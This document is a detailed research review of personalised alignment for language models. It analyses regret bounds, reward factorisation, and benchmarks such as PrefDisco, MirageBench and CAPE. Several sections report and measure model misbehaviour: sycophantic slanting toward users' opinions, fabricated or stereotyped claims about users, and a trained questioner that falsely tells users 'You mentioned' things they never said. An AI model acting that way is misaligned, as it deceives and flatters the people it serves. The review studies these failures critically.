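Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a system that serves users one after another and learns from each choice. Its regret is the total reward it has lost by ranking the wrong response first for a user. Kang proves that regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if and only if a version of the diversity condition holds. This version requires the users' weights to span every direction in the features that could change someone's best response. If it fails,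 worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, for every learner in a broad class. Intuitively, if no user puts weight on some feature, the system cannot learn to measure it from their choices.

The practical difference may be modest, since a logarithm only doubles as the number of rounds grows from a thousand to a million. The condition also doesn't require people to disagree. If everyone cared about the same single feature with the same weight, the population would meet the condition, but the population-average response would already be ideal. Kang's theorem is about how quickly a system can find each user's best response, not how much better that response is than the average one. In the simulation of online learning, regret did level off, but the run used about 40,000 choices from each of ten users, while an assistant has perhaps five from a new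 user.

### Users whom the shared features do not fit

A user may care about something that the shared features do not measure. Suppose the features cover plain language and research evidence, but a user mainly wants answers laid out as checklists. The model fits weights that explain this user's choices as well as those two features allow. More choices make the weights more precise, but the model still cannot represent the preference for checklists.

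*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts a large model by adding the product of two small matrices to its weights, which requires training far fewer parameters than changing every weight separately. Here, all users share one of the small matrices, and each user has their own version of the other. The shared matrix fixes a set of directions in which the reward model can change, and the user's own matrix determines how far it moves in each.

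They do not assume that these directions fit everybody. Their guarantee resembles the one from Park and colleagues but has two extra terms under the root, neither of which shrinks as users supply more choices. One is a bias term, b_i, the squared distance between the adjustment that user i needs and the closest one that the best set of shared directions allows. The other grows with the total variation between users that those directions miss. Both terms are zero if the shared directions fit everyone exactly.

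Liu and colleagues also bound the average loss across users, and the individual terms no longer appear in this bound. It summarises overall performance reasonably well, but it can hide a badly served user. If the directions fit 99 of 100 users perfectly and the last user has b_i = 4, the mean of b_i is only 0.04.

Park and colleagues ask for diverse users, while Liu and colleagues conclude that similar users are easier to serve, but the two positions are compatible. Ideally, users differ along all of the shared directions, so that their choices can be used to identify those directions, and differ little in any other way.

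A system can also avoid relying on shared features. *Adaptive Clustering and Personalization in Multi-Agent Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Sankararaman and Ramchandran, 2022) studies recommendations over T rounds, in which users give numerical feedback on each item. In each of the first √T rounds, the algorithm recommends the same item to everybody to learn the average user's preferences. It then learns how each user deviates from that average. Apart from smaller terms, a user's regret grows in proportion to ε√(dT), where ε is the user's distance from the average and d is the number of item features.

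Someone close to the average therefore loses little while the system learns about them, and someone far from it does about as well as they would with a system that learned from their data alone. However, the system has to learn each person's deviation from the average in all d dimensions, which can be too much when there are few rounds and many dimensions. Reward factorisation has to learn only k weights per person.

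### Conditions for beating the average

Shared structure can beat the average only if people differ in ways that change which response suits them. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the first response disappoints 49% of users every time, and one that gives each response in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows which response each user prefers can satisfy everyone, if those preferences are firm.

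Barreto and colleagues show that when people agree, a reward model that can distinguish users has no better best fit than a pooled one, and may need more data to reach it because it has more possibilities to rule out. Even in a population that is divided overall, personalisation may not help everyone. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) notes that for some users there may be no axis of personalisation that beats the baseline response.

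Each user also has to provide enough information about their preferences, and well-chosen questions can get more of it from a few answers. The estimation procedure in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* starts with a random pair of responses, then selects the prompt and pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. This helps only if the features are good, and learning good features depends more on the number of annotators than on how much each one contributes.

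Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between a model's error on the training data and its error in the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound stays above zero no matter how many choices each one makes. Suppose, for example, that the loss runs from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.04 within annotators and 0.01 between them. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.047 for 100 annotators who make ten choices each. Unlimited choices from the same 100 people would lower it only to 0.042, while one choice from each of 1,000 people would lower it to 0.020. But one choice is too little to fit a person's weights, so a developer who wants to learn individual differences has to balance the number of annotators against the number of choices each makes.

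The structure must then carry over to the users and tasks that the system will meet. The bound on annotators assumes that new users come from the same population as the old ones. Correlations, like preferences, can also change with the task. If a developer learns a correlation of 0.7 on one task, reusing it on another beats the average only if the true correlation there is above 0.35. At 0.3, the error is 1.07 times that of the average. The population-average response also needs data on the new task, but does not need the correlations to stay the same.

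Finally, the system's confidence has to match its evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing factorisation methods for reducing a user's weights to a single best estimate without recording how uncertain it is. The earlier example with two user types illustrates the problem. There are nine patients for every therapist, and patients want terminology at level 1 while therapists want it at level 5. Suppose patients pick a technical response over a plain one 20% of the time and therapists do so 90% of the time.

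A new user picks the technical response once. Therapists are more likely to make this choice, but they are rare, so the probability that the user is a therapist is one in three. A system that assumes the user belongs to the group most likely to make this choice would treat them as a therapist and write at level 5, for an expected squared error of 10.7. Writing at the population average, level 1.4, gives an error of 4.4. A system that weights each possibility by its probability would write at about level 2.3, for an error of 3.6. If the user picks the technical response a second time, the probability that they are a therapist rises to 69%. Writing at level 5 then gives an error of 4.9, compared with 9.0 for the population average.

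## Simulated users: asking questions against giving a generic response

In theory, even one answer from a user should improve a response on average, provided the system gives that answer the right weight. The language models behind commercial assistants have no explicit formula for this weight. They can ask questions and take the answers into account, but nothing guarantees that they do either well. Li and colleagues built the PrefDisco benchmark to test whether a model gives a better response after questioning a simulated user than it would without asking anything.

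### How PrefDisco works

For the benchmark, published at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Li and colleagues drew 100 problems from each of ten existing question sets with known correct answers. The sets cover mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME), logic (LogiQA), materials science (MascQA), medicine (MedQA), school science (ScienceQA), general knowledge (MMLU and SimpleQA), and everyday and social reasoning (CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA).

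The users are 100 personas written by language models, each with an age, a job, a personality and areas of expertise. Ten personas bring each problem to the assistant, for a total of 1,000 scenarios per question set and 10,000 overall. For each scenario, a language model writes a preference profile with 20 to 25 criteria and a rubric for grading each criterion from 1 to 5.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under three conditions:

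- In the baseline condition, the model sees only the problem and writes a generic response.
- In the discovery condition, instructions tell the model to learn about the user's background, goals and preferences before answering. It has up to five turns.
- In the oracle condition, the model receives the persona and the full preference profile at the start.

In the discovery condition, another language model plays a passive user. It answers each question truthfully in as few words as possible and states a preference only when the assistant asks about it directly. GPT-4.1 then grades the final response against the rubrics to produce PrefAlign, the weighted score described earlier. Li and colleagues convert the discovery scores to percent of oracle, using each model's own generic and oracle responses.

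### How often questioning made answers worse

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), the model's answers after questioning users suited them worse, on average, than its generic responses.

The 29.0% is a share of combinations, each scored by its average over 1,000 scenarios, so a combination with a positive score may still include hundreds of users who got a worse answer. Li and colleagues compared questioning only with generic responses and did not create population-average ones, so their result does not show how often questioning would do worse than a population-average response.

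Questioning helped in the other 149 combinations, but usually not by much. The mean of all 210 scores is about 7, so on average questioning covered about 7% of the distance from the generic response to the oracle response. The table gives the range for each task, with means calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Models below generic (of 21) | Mean percent of oracle | Lowest score | Highest score |
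|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 10 | 1.9 | −23.8 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 21.9 (o4-mini) |
| AIME | 5 | 11.9 | −25.4 (Claude 3 Opus) | 40.3 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| LogiQA | 11 | 0.2 | −50.4 (o3) | 38.8 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1) |
| MascQA | 6 | 9.5 | −11.6 (GPT-4.1) | 31.1 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| MedQA | 5 | 7.8 | −26.9 (GPT-4.1) | 35.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| ScienceQA | 3 | 6.9 | −9.2 (two models) | 23.9 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
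| MMLU | 5 | 9.4 | −11.3 (GPT-4.1) | 27.9 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| SimpleQA | 6 | 4.5 | −47.7 (o3-mini) | 27.9 (o1-mini) |
| CommonsenseQA | 6 | 6.3 | −16.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 25.2 (GPT-4o) |
| SocialIQA | 4 | 10.1 | −8.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1) | 29.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The results depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse than its generic response on nine of the ten tasks, while its successor, o4-mini, did better on all ten. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not do worse than their generic responses on any task. Newer models were not consistently better, since Claude 3 Opus outscored the later Claude Sonnet 4 on nine tasks. These scores cannot be used to rank the models' answers in absolute terms, because each model has its own reference points.

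Some of the negative scores may be noise. Nine are within two points of zero, and the published table has no confidence intervals. But 23 are below −10, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Too few questions

Li and colleagues mainly blame a lack of questions. Models asked fewer than 1.5 per conversation on average (the paper gives both 1.42 and 1.48), although they had five turns. Scores were higher where models asked more, with a correlation of 0.445. The relationship was strongest for Gemini models and about a quarter as strong for Claude models.

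One of the published conversations shows how little a model can learn from two questions. The user is a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi who needs help with a word problem about students at a party. Her profile has 23 criteria, including visual explanations, gardening analogies and reassurance. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether she wanted to go through the solution step by step, and she replied, "Step by step." The model used its second question to check the wording of the problem.

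The final answer scored 2.56, compared with 2.82 for the generic response and 4.06 for the oracle response. This is −21 percent of oracle, meaning that the score fell below the generic score by 21 percent of the gap between generic and oracle. The model discovered only one preference, for a step-by-step answer, and the generic response already met it. The final answer also left out the check at the end of the generic solution, and its grade for trial-and-error support fell from 3 to 1.

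No criterion in this profile has more than 5.4% of the weight, so raising one grade from 1 to 5 would add at most 0.22 to the score, less than a fifth of the gap between the generic and oracle responses. One or two answers can therefore raise the score only slightly without shared structure like that used by Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*.

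Blaming the number of questions has problems, though. The instructions in the discovery condition told models to start by asking "one or two clarifying questions", which may be why they asked so few. The correlation also leaves about 80% of the variation in scores unexplained, and it does not show that asking more would help, because models that choose to ask more questions may also be better at using the answers.

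Li and colleagues tested this by making models ask exactly two, four or eight questions. Asking more questions raised scores on CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA but lowered them on MATH-500 and MascQA. Asking too few questions therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least on technical problems.

They conclude that the models struggle to reason formally while attending to preferences. They suggest that training on mathematics problems with checkable answers has limited the models to a narrow set of solution methods, which they cannot easily adapt to a user. They did not test this explanation, and it only partly fits the main results. When models could choose how many questions to ask, the highest mean score of the ten tasks was on AIME, which consists of hard competition mathematics. Scores were also higher on MascQA than on CommonsenseQA. The decline in the fixed-length runs may come partly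 from forcing models to ask questions they did not need.

### Over-correction

The other proposed cause is over-correction, in which a model changes parts of its response that already suited the user. In the earlier theory's terms, the model gives too much weight to a little information. A user who says she likes analogies may want one good analogy, but the model may fill the answer with them.

Li and colleagues infer over-correction from the negative scores and do not measure it separately. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that store users' preferences, gives more direct evidence that models apply preferences too widely. Models often applied a user's personal preferences in messages to formal, professional recipients, where those preferences did not belong. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made it apply preferences more often, both where they fitted and where they did not.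 Models that were better at following instructions showed the same pattern, probably because they treated a preference as an instruction. Improving models' general capabilities may therefore not fix this problem.

### The cost in accuracy

PrefAlign measures only how well an answer suits the user, so Li and colleagues scored correctness separately. Models answered 65.2% of problems correctly in the baseline condition, 61.8% in the oracle condition and 60.1% in the discovery condition.

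Conversation accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy. Models in the oracle condition had the correct profile and asked no questions, yet they lost 3.4 of the 5.1 points that separate baseline from discovery. Li and colleagues conclude that having to satisfy preferences itself lowers accuracy. For example, a user who is uncomfortable with algebra may need a different method, and the model may make mistakes with it. The effect varied by subject, with accuracy falling by 12.1% on AIME but rising by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA.

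Some of the loss may instead come from telling models to put preferences first. In the oracle condition, the model's instructions said that the evaluation would measure how well its explanation matched the user's preferences, and called this its "primary goal". The discovery condition ended with the same message, while the baseline condition had no such instruction. An oracle condition that put correctness first would separate the two explanations.

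Some evidence suggests that personal information can reduce accuracy even when the answer should stay the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave models a user profile along with questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge whose answers did not depend on the user. Accuracy fell by up to 4.3%. The models had no reason to choose a different method for these users, so the profile seems to have acted as a distraction.

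In either case, the oracle response is an upper reference point for how well a response fits the user, but not for its overall quality. In another published example, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved a number-theory problem correctly in its generic response but got it wrong after personalising. A user would presumably prefer the correct answer, even if the wrong one matched their tastes better.

### Invented facts about users

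A model that asks one or two questions has to guess the rest of the profile. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make unsupported guesses. Their benchmark, MirageBench, gives the model only three casual facts about each of 150 personas. For example, a user might be a software engineer who went rock climbing last weekend and owns a cat. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, did six tasks for each persona, such as choosing a birthday gift or writing a dating profile.

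A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims about users in the responses into four classes. Grounded claims restate a fact, and reasonable ones go one common-sense step beyond it. Stereotyped claims rely on assumptions about a group, such as engineers, and fabricated ones have no basis in the facts. Sun and colleagues call stereotyped and fabricated claims over-inference. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims were over-inference, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B.

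These rates partly reflect the tasks. The instructions told models to be "specific and personalized", and one task asked them to describe the user's home, which they could only guess at. Over-inference reached 57.8% on that task, compared with 27.0% for birthday gifts. When asked to list what they could infer from the facts, models made errors in fewer than 5% of their claims. They can therefore distinguish evidence from guesswork fairly well, but often fail to do so when writing for the user.

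An invented fact can make a response worse than the generic one. Suppose a generic response about back pain uses technical terminology at level 3, and the model raises this to level 5 on the assumption that a software engineer will want it. The squared error falls from 4 to 0 if the user wants level 5, but rises from 1 to 9 if the user wants level 2. If these are the only two possibilities, the assumption has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat the generic response on average.

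MirageBench does not show how often this happens, because Sun and colleagues did not measure how over-inference affects the quality of recommendations or users' satisfaction. The benchmark also counts an unsupported guess as over-inference even if it is true, and a true guess could improve the response. A false guess may also be harmless if it does not affect anything the user cares about.

Wrong guesses could do more damage if a system stores them. In a pilot with two personas, the average number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's memory grew from 18.5 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. The model removed only 0.4% of its stored attributes per round. However, the instructions required models to keep earlier entries unless the user contradicted them, so some of this growth was due to the test's design.

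### When the model has a full profile

Unlike MirageBench, the study by Wang and colleagues compares personalised responses with generic ones. They tested 13 models with no information about the user, with a profile of ten attributes, with memories of earlier conversations, and with both the profile and the memories. They supplied the profiles themselves, so the study does not test invented facts.

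The study measured three side effects. Irrelevant personalisation means bringing up personal details that have no bearing on the question. For example, one model defined gross domestic product for a retired police officer by comparing it with crime statistics. Preference narrowing means leaving out options useful to the user. Sycophancy means slanting an answer towards the user's opinions. On all three measures, a higher score means less of the side effect.

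The table shows average scores across the models. It also shows how useful annotators found the responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Side effect | Score, generic | Score, profile and memory | Usefulness, generic | Usefulness, profile only | Usefulness, profile and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | 99.9 | 54.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Preference narrowing | 81.3 | 39.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
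| Sycophancy | 86.9 | 25.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The scores fell by about 46, 42 and 62 points, but the usefulness ratings barely changed. Part of the fall in the first row is automatic, since a model with no profile cannot mention its details. The second row is harder to dismiss. Generic responses included 81.3% of the options that a judge model rated as useful to the particular user, and personalised responses included fewer than half as many. When asked about ways to earn extra income, models steered younger users towards online surveys and did not suggest consulting to users in poor health.

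Annotators still rated the narrower lists almost as highly as the generic ones. A short list may be easier to use, or the annotators may not have noticed what was missing. They were also judging on behalf of other people. The study therefore shows that a profile can change a response in undesirable ways, but not that it usually makes the response worse than the generic one.

Wang and colleagues also had models decide, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personalisation from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for avoiding preference narrowing rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. It seems easier to stop a model from mentioning a user's background than to stop that background from influencing its recommendations.

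Scoring responses by fit can also reward sycophancy. If a user with a low opinion of Hegel wants an assessment that agrees with them, a slanted answer fits better than a balanced one. PrefDisco avoids most such cases because its criteria concern how to explain something, not what to conclude, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for sycophancy.

### Limits of the simulated evidence

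PrefDisco probably makes users look more individual than real users are. Its criteria came from a prompt for "unique preferences that wouldn't apply to everyone". A generic or population-average response would almost never satisfy the resulting criteria, such as gardening analogies for the floral designer. Real users may have more ordinary preferences, and a good generic response would then be closer to the oracle response.

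The simulated users also behave differently from many real ones. They never volunteer information, which makes their preferences harder to discover, but they have a definite preference on every criterion and can always state it, which makes discovery easier. It is not clear which effect is larger.

The grading is another weakness. The judge, GPT-4.1, was also one of the 21 models under test and one of three that helped write the personas and rubrics. Its grades were sometimes inconsistent. In the floral designer's case, it graded the generic solution 1 for real-world connection and the personalised one 3, although both solved the same problem about students and neither added any real-world context.

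Li and colleagues checked part of the benchmark with human annotators. Three computer science graduate students judged whether each of 400 criteria was relevant to its problem. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.463, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the students judged only relevance, the check does not show whether people would agree with the judge's grades or whether real users would prefer the responses that scored higher.

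The paper also reports that annotators agreed with their own majority vote 61.5% of the time. This cannot be right, because at least two of three annotators always side with the majority on a yes-or-no question, so average agreement is at least 66.7%. The figure may instead describe how often the majority accepted the language model's choice of relevant criteria. If so, the model did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

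The generic and discovery conditions also differ in several ways. In the discovery condition, the model has a conversation, learns something about the user, and receives an instruction to match the user's preferences. A useful control would have given the model the same instruction without any information about the user. This would have shown whether the negative scores come from misusing the user's answers or from trying too hard to personalise.

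Finally, PrefDisco tested models from 2024 and 2025. There appears to be no published rerun on newer ones, so the 29.0% may not hold for current assistants. *PairPref* (2026) tests eight models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on a related problem. It pairs a situation in which a remembered preference should guide the answer with one in which the model should set it aside. A model scores zero if it always uses the preference or never uses it. This tests for over-correction more directly than PrefDisco does, but it doesn't measure whether the answers suit users better than generic ones.

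## Simulated users: learned preference correlations against the population average

Bose and colleagues used four of the PrefDisco question sets and added the population-average response, which Li and colleagues had left out of their comparison. They also tested PEP, their method for learning which preferences tend to go together. They renamed it CAPE (Cold start Adaptive Preference Elicitation with Priors) for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

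After asking five questions, CAPE beat the population average on all four question sets, but only by about five percentage points on the percent-of-oracle metric. The population average, which requires no questions, scored between 72% and 82%.

### How CAPE works

1. A developer collects complete preference profiles from many people and fits a model of how preferences on different criteria go together.
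2. For a new user, the system picks one criterion and asks what level they want, from 1 to 5. The user can also answer that they have no preference.
3. The system updates its predictions for the other criteria and uses them to pick the next question, up to a total of five.
4. It builds a full profile from the user's answers and its predictions for the criteria it did not ask about.
5. It gives the task and the profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

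Only the first step involves training. GPT-4.1 also writes the responses for the methods CAPE is compared with, so the methods differ only in the profile GPT-4.1 receives.

In one published example, two users wanted to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asked both about conversational tone. One user answered 5, and CAPE then asked about humour, real-world examples and storytelling. The other answered 1, and CAPE then asked about formal definitions, structure and thorough coverage. It found all three of each user's preferences.

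### Updating predictions after an answer

The simplest version of CAPE sorts people into types. Suppose 60% of users are casual and 40% are formal, and the system asks a new user how conversational its response should be. A casual user gives a low answer with probability 0.2 and a formal user with probability 0.9. If the answer is low, Bayes' rule multiplies each type's share by that type's probability of giving a low answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

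| Type | Share before | Probability of a low answer | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Formal | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The answer also changes the prediction for criteria the system has not asked about. Suppose casual users want humour at level 4 on average and formal users want it at level 1.5. Before the answer, the predicted humour level is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.0, which is the population mean. Afterwards, the prediction falls to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1.5, or about 2.1. A high answer on tone would have raised it to about 3.8.

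Bose and colleagues tested several rules for choosing the next question. Uncertainty sampling picks the criterion whose answer is hardest to predict, while information gain picks the one whose answer should reveal most about the user. Suppose half the users of each type want bullet points. Uncertainty sampling would rank this question slightly above the one about tone, where 48% of users give a low answer, because an even split is hardest to predict. But an answer about bullet points reveals nothing about the user's type. The question about tone removes on average 0.38 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the user's type, so information gain ranks it higher. Each rule also has a randomised version, which usually picks a high-scoring question but not always the top one.

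The main results use Bayesian linear regression instead of types, because it did better on every question set. It fits a separate equation for each criterion. For humour, the equation has this form, where the sum runs over the other criteria j:

predicted humour = intercept + Σ (aⱼ × askedⱼ + bⱼ × answerⱼ)

Here askedⱼ is 1 if the user has given a level for criterion j and 0 otherwise, and answerⱼ is that level on a rescaled range, or 0 if there is none. Suppose the equation predicts a user's level for humour, the only other criterion is conversational tone, the intercept is 3.0, a is −1.2, b is 2.4, and answers run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. Before the system asks about tone, the prediction for humour is 3.0. It becomes 1.8 if the user gives tone the lowest level and 4.2 if they give it the highest. Without the askedⱼ term, the prediction would be the same for a user who gave tone the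 lowest level as for one who had not answered.

The method is Bayesian because it keeps a normal distribution over the weights rather than a single best value. Its prediction is therefore also a normal distribution, with mean μᵀz and variance zᵀΣz + σ². Here z is the list of inputs, μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the weights, and σ² is the variance that remains between users who give the same answers. The term zᵀΣz is large when the training profiles provide little evidence about how to interpret a user's answers. The rules for choosing questions use these variances.

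The model is very small, with roughly 12,000 parameters for about 400 criteria. Bose and colleagues restrict each problem to its 15 most relevant criteria, so the equation for each criterion has two inputs for each of the 14 others and an intercept, which makes 29 parameters.

### Results on four question sets

Bose and colleagues used problems from MedQA, AIME, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, with 50 simulated users for each of the 100 problems in a set. They trained on 80% of the problems and tested on the rest.

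Three of the competing methods ask questions, and all three use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta:

- Prompting gives the model instructions to ask informative questions and then summarise the user's preferences.
- CollabLLM is a version of the model that other researchers trained with DPO to be a better partner in long conversations generally.
- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each conversation several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more probable. The score is how well the final response suits the user.

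The population-average baseline needs no questioner because GPT-4.1 receives the mean profile. The table gives scores as a percentage of the oracle score, with standard deviations over repeated runs. The means in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Questions | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5 | 22.3 ± 2.1 | 29.1 ± 2.3 | 31.4 ± 2.2 | 18.2 ± 1.9 | 25.3 |
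| CollabLLM | 5 | 20.3 ± 1.2 | 26.4 ± 1.3 | 24.8 ± 1.0 | 20.0 ± 2.0 | 22.9 |
| GRPO | 5 | 71.4 ± 2.8 | 76.2 ± 2.4 | 71.3 ± 3.1 | 55.2 ± 2.9 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 ± 1.4 | 74.3 ± 1.8 | 82.1 ± 1.2 | 72.4 ± 1.3 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 ± 1.2 | 80.1 ± 1.4 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 78.2 ± 1.1 | 80.8 |

In the conference abstract, Bose and colleagues compare CAPE's score of 80.8 with 68.5 for reinforcement learning, a lead of about 12 points. They leave out the population average, which also beat reinforcement learning. CAPE leads the average by 5.3 points, ranging from 4.2 on MedQA to 5.8 on AIME and CommonsenseQA. CAPE closes about a fifth of the gap between the average and the oracle response.

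As a rough rule, two results clearly differ if the gap between them is larger than the sum of their standard deviations. By that rule, CAPE clearly beats the average on all four datasets. GRPO and the average don't clearly differ on MedQA and AIME, but GRPO is clearly worse on SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10.8 and 17.2 points. CAPE's lead over GRPO on AIME barely meets the rule, at 3.9 points against summed standard deviations of 3.8. Prompting and CollabLLM clearly differ only on SocialIQA.

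These standard deviations may understate the uncertainty. Each set has only 20 test problems, and a different 20 might have given different scores. For GRPO, the spread comes from four checkpoints late in a single training run, so it is little guide to how another run would turn out.

The lead over the average is also small on the judge's scale. CAPE's raw score on MedQA was 4.44 out of 5, which is 77.4% of the way from the generic response to the oracle response. Since the oracle response cannot score above 5, the distance between the two is at most about 2.5 points, and a lead of 4.2% of that distance is at most about 0.1 points. Tests with simulated users cannot show whether real people would notice the difference or think it worth answering five questions for.

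Bose and colleagues also count how many questions each method needs to reach a given score. GRPO needed 2.5 times as many as CAPE on AIME and 7 times as many on MedQA. On the other two sets, GRPO scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But the population average is hard to beat on this measure, since it reaches 75.5 with no questions.

In CAPE's favour, it needs little that a population average doesn't. Both methods need complete profiles from other people, and CAPE adds only a small regression and the questions themselves.

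### Why reinforcement learning fell below the average

GRPO gets the same kind of information about preferences as CAPE, but in a less useful form. Its only training signal is one score at the end of each conversation. If a conversation with five questions ends in a good response, the score does not show which questions helped. CAPE learns from profiles that contain a separate level for each criterion, so it does not need to infer which questions helped.

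GRPO often asked every user the same questions. Bose and colleagues measured adaptivity, which is how often the next question differs when two users give different answers to the same question. GRPO's adaptivity was 0% on AIME and between 21% and 28% on the other sets. CAPE's was between 39% and 62%.

One published conversation concerns a psychiatric case involving a 12-year-old girl. The user, a violin maker from Kraków, wants to see the symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and to go at his own pace. The GRPO-trained model asked him about hands-on verification, storytelling, error prevention, collaborative problem solving and interactive learning. He had no preference on four of the five, and the model did not ask about either of the things he cared about. For the same problem, it asked seven other users with quite different preferences the same first three questions.

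A fixed list of questions can still work if the same criteria keep coming up. Bose and colleagues use this to explain where GRPO scored below the population average. The overlap of criteria between problems was 5% to 8% on MedQA and AIME but only 3% on SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA. This explanation fits CommonsenseQA, where GRPO scored 55.2. It fits SocialIQA less well, because GRPO scored almost exactly the same there as on MedQA and fell further behind because the population average scored higher.

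On AIME, GRPO never changed its next question in response to an answer, yet it scored 76.2, about level with the population average. It had probably learned what most users want and relied on that, though the users' answers could still have contributed something. CollabLLM had an adaptivity of 75% on SocialIQA but scored only 24.8, because it asked about general matters such as the user's background and how they like to learn.

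Simulated users can also hide a questioner's faults. When Bose and colleagues trained another version of the questioner with simulated users who answered more fully, it began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never said. The simulated users accepted these false claims, so training did not correct the habit.

### The sample-complexity argument

Bose and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the gap between CAPE and reinforcement learning. The number of possible question sequences grows exponentially with the number of questions. With 20 criteria and five questions, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 sequences, or about 1.9 million. A learner that receives only a single score per conversation may have to try a large share of them.

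Learning from complete profiles takes much less data. Suppose there are K user types and C criteria, each with V possible levels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of profiles needed to estimate the preferences to within ε grows like KCV/ε². Each profile takes up to C questions, so the total number of questions grows like KC²V/ε². With two types, 20 criteria and five levels, KC²V is 4,000. The number of questions the system will later ask a new user does not affect this total, because the developer collects the profiles beforehand.

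This argument depends on the developer being able to question people, or simulated people, about every criterion. Once the system knows a user's type, the user's preferences on different criteria must also be independent of each other. Finally, the types must be distinct enough to tell apart; otherwise, recovering them can take far more data.

The treatment of reinforcement learning is pessimistic by comparison. It assumes a learner must explore the sequences more or less one by one, but a language model can generalise. If asking about tone early works well in one conversation, it will probably work in similar ones. The argument is a good reason to expect trouble with a single final score, but it does not prove that reinforcement learning must fail. Bose and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, which would keep CAPE's regression and train a questioner on top of it, with a reward after every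 question.

The argument also has no bearing on whether CAPE should beat the population average. If anything, it favours the average, which has even fewer values to estimate. For a problem with 15 criteria, the average has 15 and CAPE's equations have 435.

### What the correlations add

To find out which parts of CAPE produce its lead, Bose and colleagues removed them one at a time. Five questions closed 24% of the remaining gap when CAPE used the learned correlations, but without them the score stayed near the population average however many questions the system asked.

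The choice of questions mattered much less. When CAPE picked its questions at random but kept the correlations, it still closed 21% of the gap. Careful selection saved about one question, since five chosen questions did as well as six random ones. On the judge's scale, random selection scored 0.01 below the best rule on every question set, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On AIME, random selection scored slightly above two of the four more sophisticated rules.

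This makes sense if many criteria share a common factor, because almost any answer then gives some information about the other criteria. It also suggests that a developer should work on the profiles before the questioning strategy.

The result without correlations is lower than one might expect, though. Five questions cover a fifth of the 25 criteria, so recording the answers alone should correct about a fifth of the levels a user cares about. Asking about every criterion should bring the response close to the oracle response. Either the version without correlations used the answers poorly, or something other than wrong levels limited its result. One possible cause is that a predicted profile includes levels for criteria to which the user is indifferent, while the oracle profile lists only the few the user cares about.

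### Why the average scores so high

The judge's scale may be part of the explanation. A perfect match scores 5, a partial match 3, a complete mismatch 1, and a response that does not address the criterion 0. A response that treats a topic at entirely the wrong level therefore scores higher than one that leaves it out.

GPT-4.1's prompt for the generic response contains only the problem, while its prompt for the population-average response adds a list of criteria that includes the ones this user cares about. Much of the average's lead over the generic response may come from naming the right criteria, more than from the mean levels. This is an inference, since Bose and colleagues did not test the effect of the list separately.

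The violin maker's preferences show how large the effect could be. He wants symptom patterns and control over pace, both at level 5. Suppose the two criteria have equal weight and the generic response scores 0 on the first and 3 on the second, for an average of 1.5. If GPT-4.1 were given the names of both criteria and its response targeted the middle of each scale, it might score 3 on both. That would close 43 percent of the gap between the generic score and the oracle score of 5, without any information about what levels he or anyone else wants.

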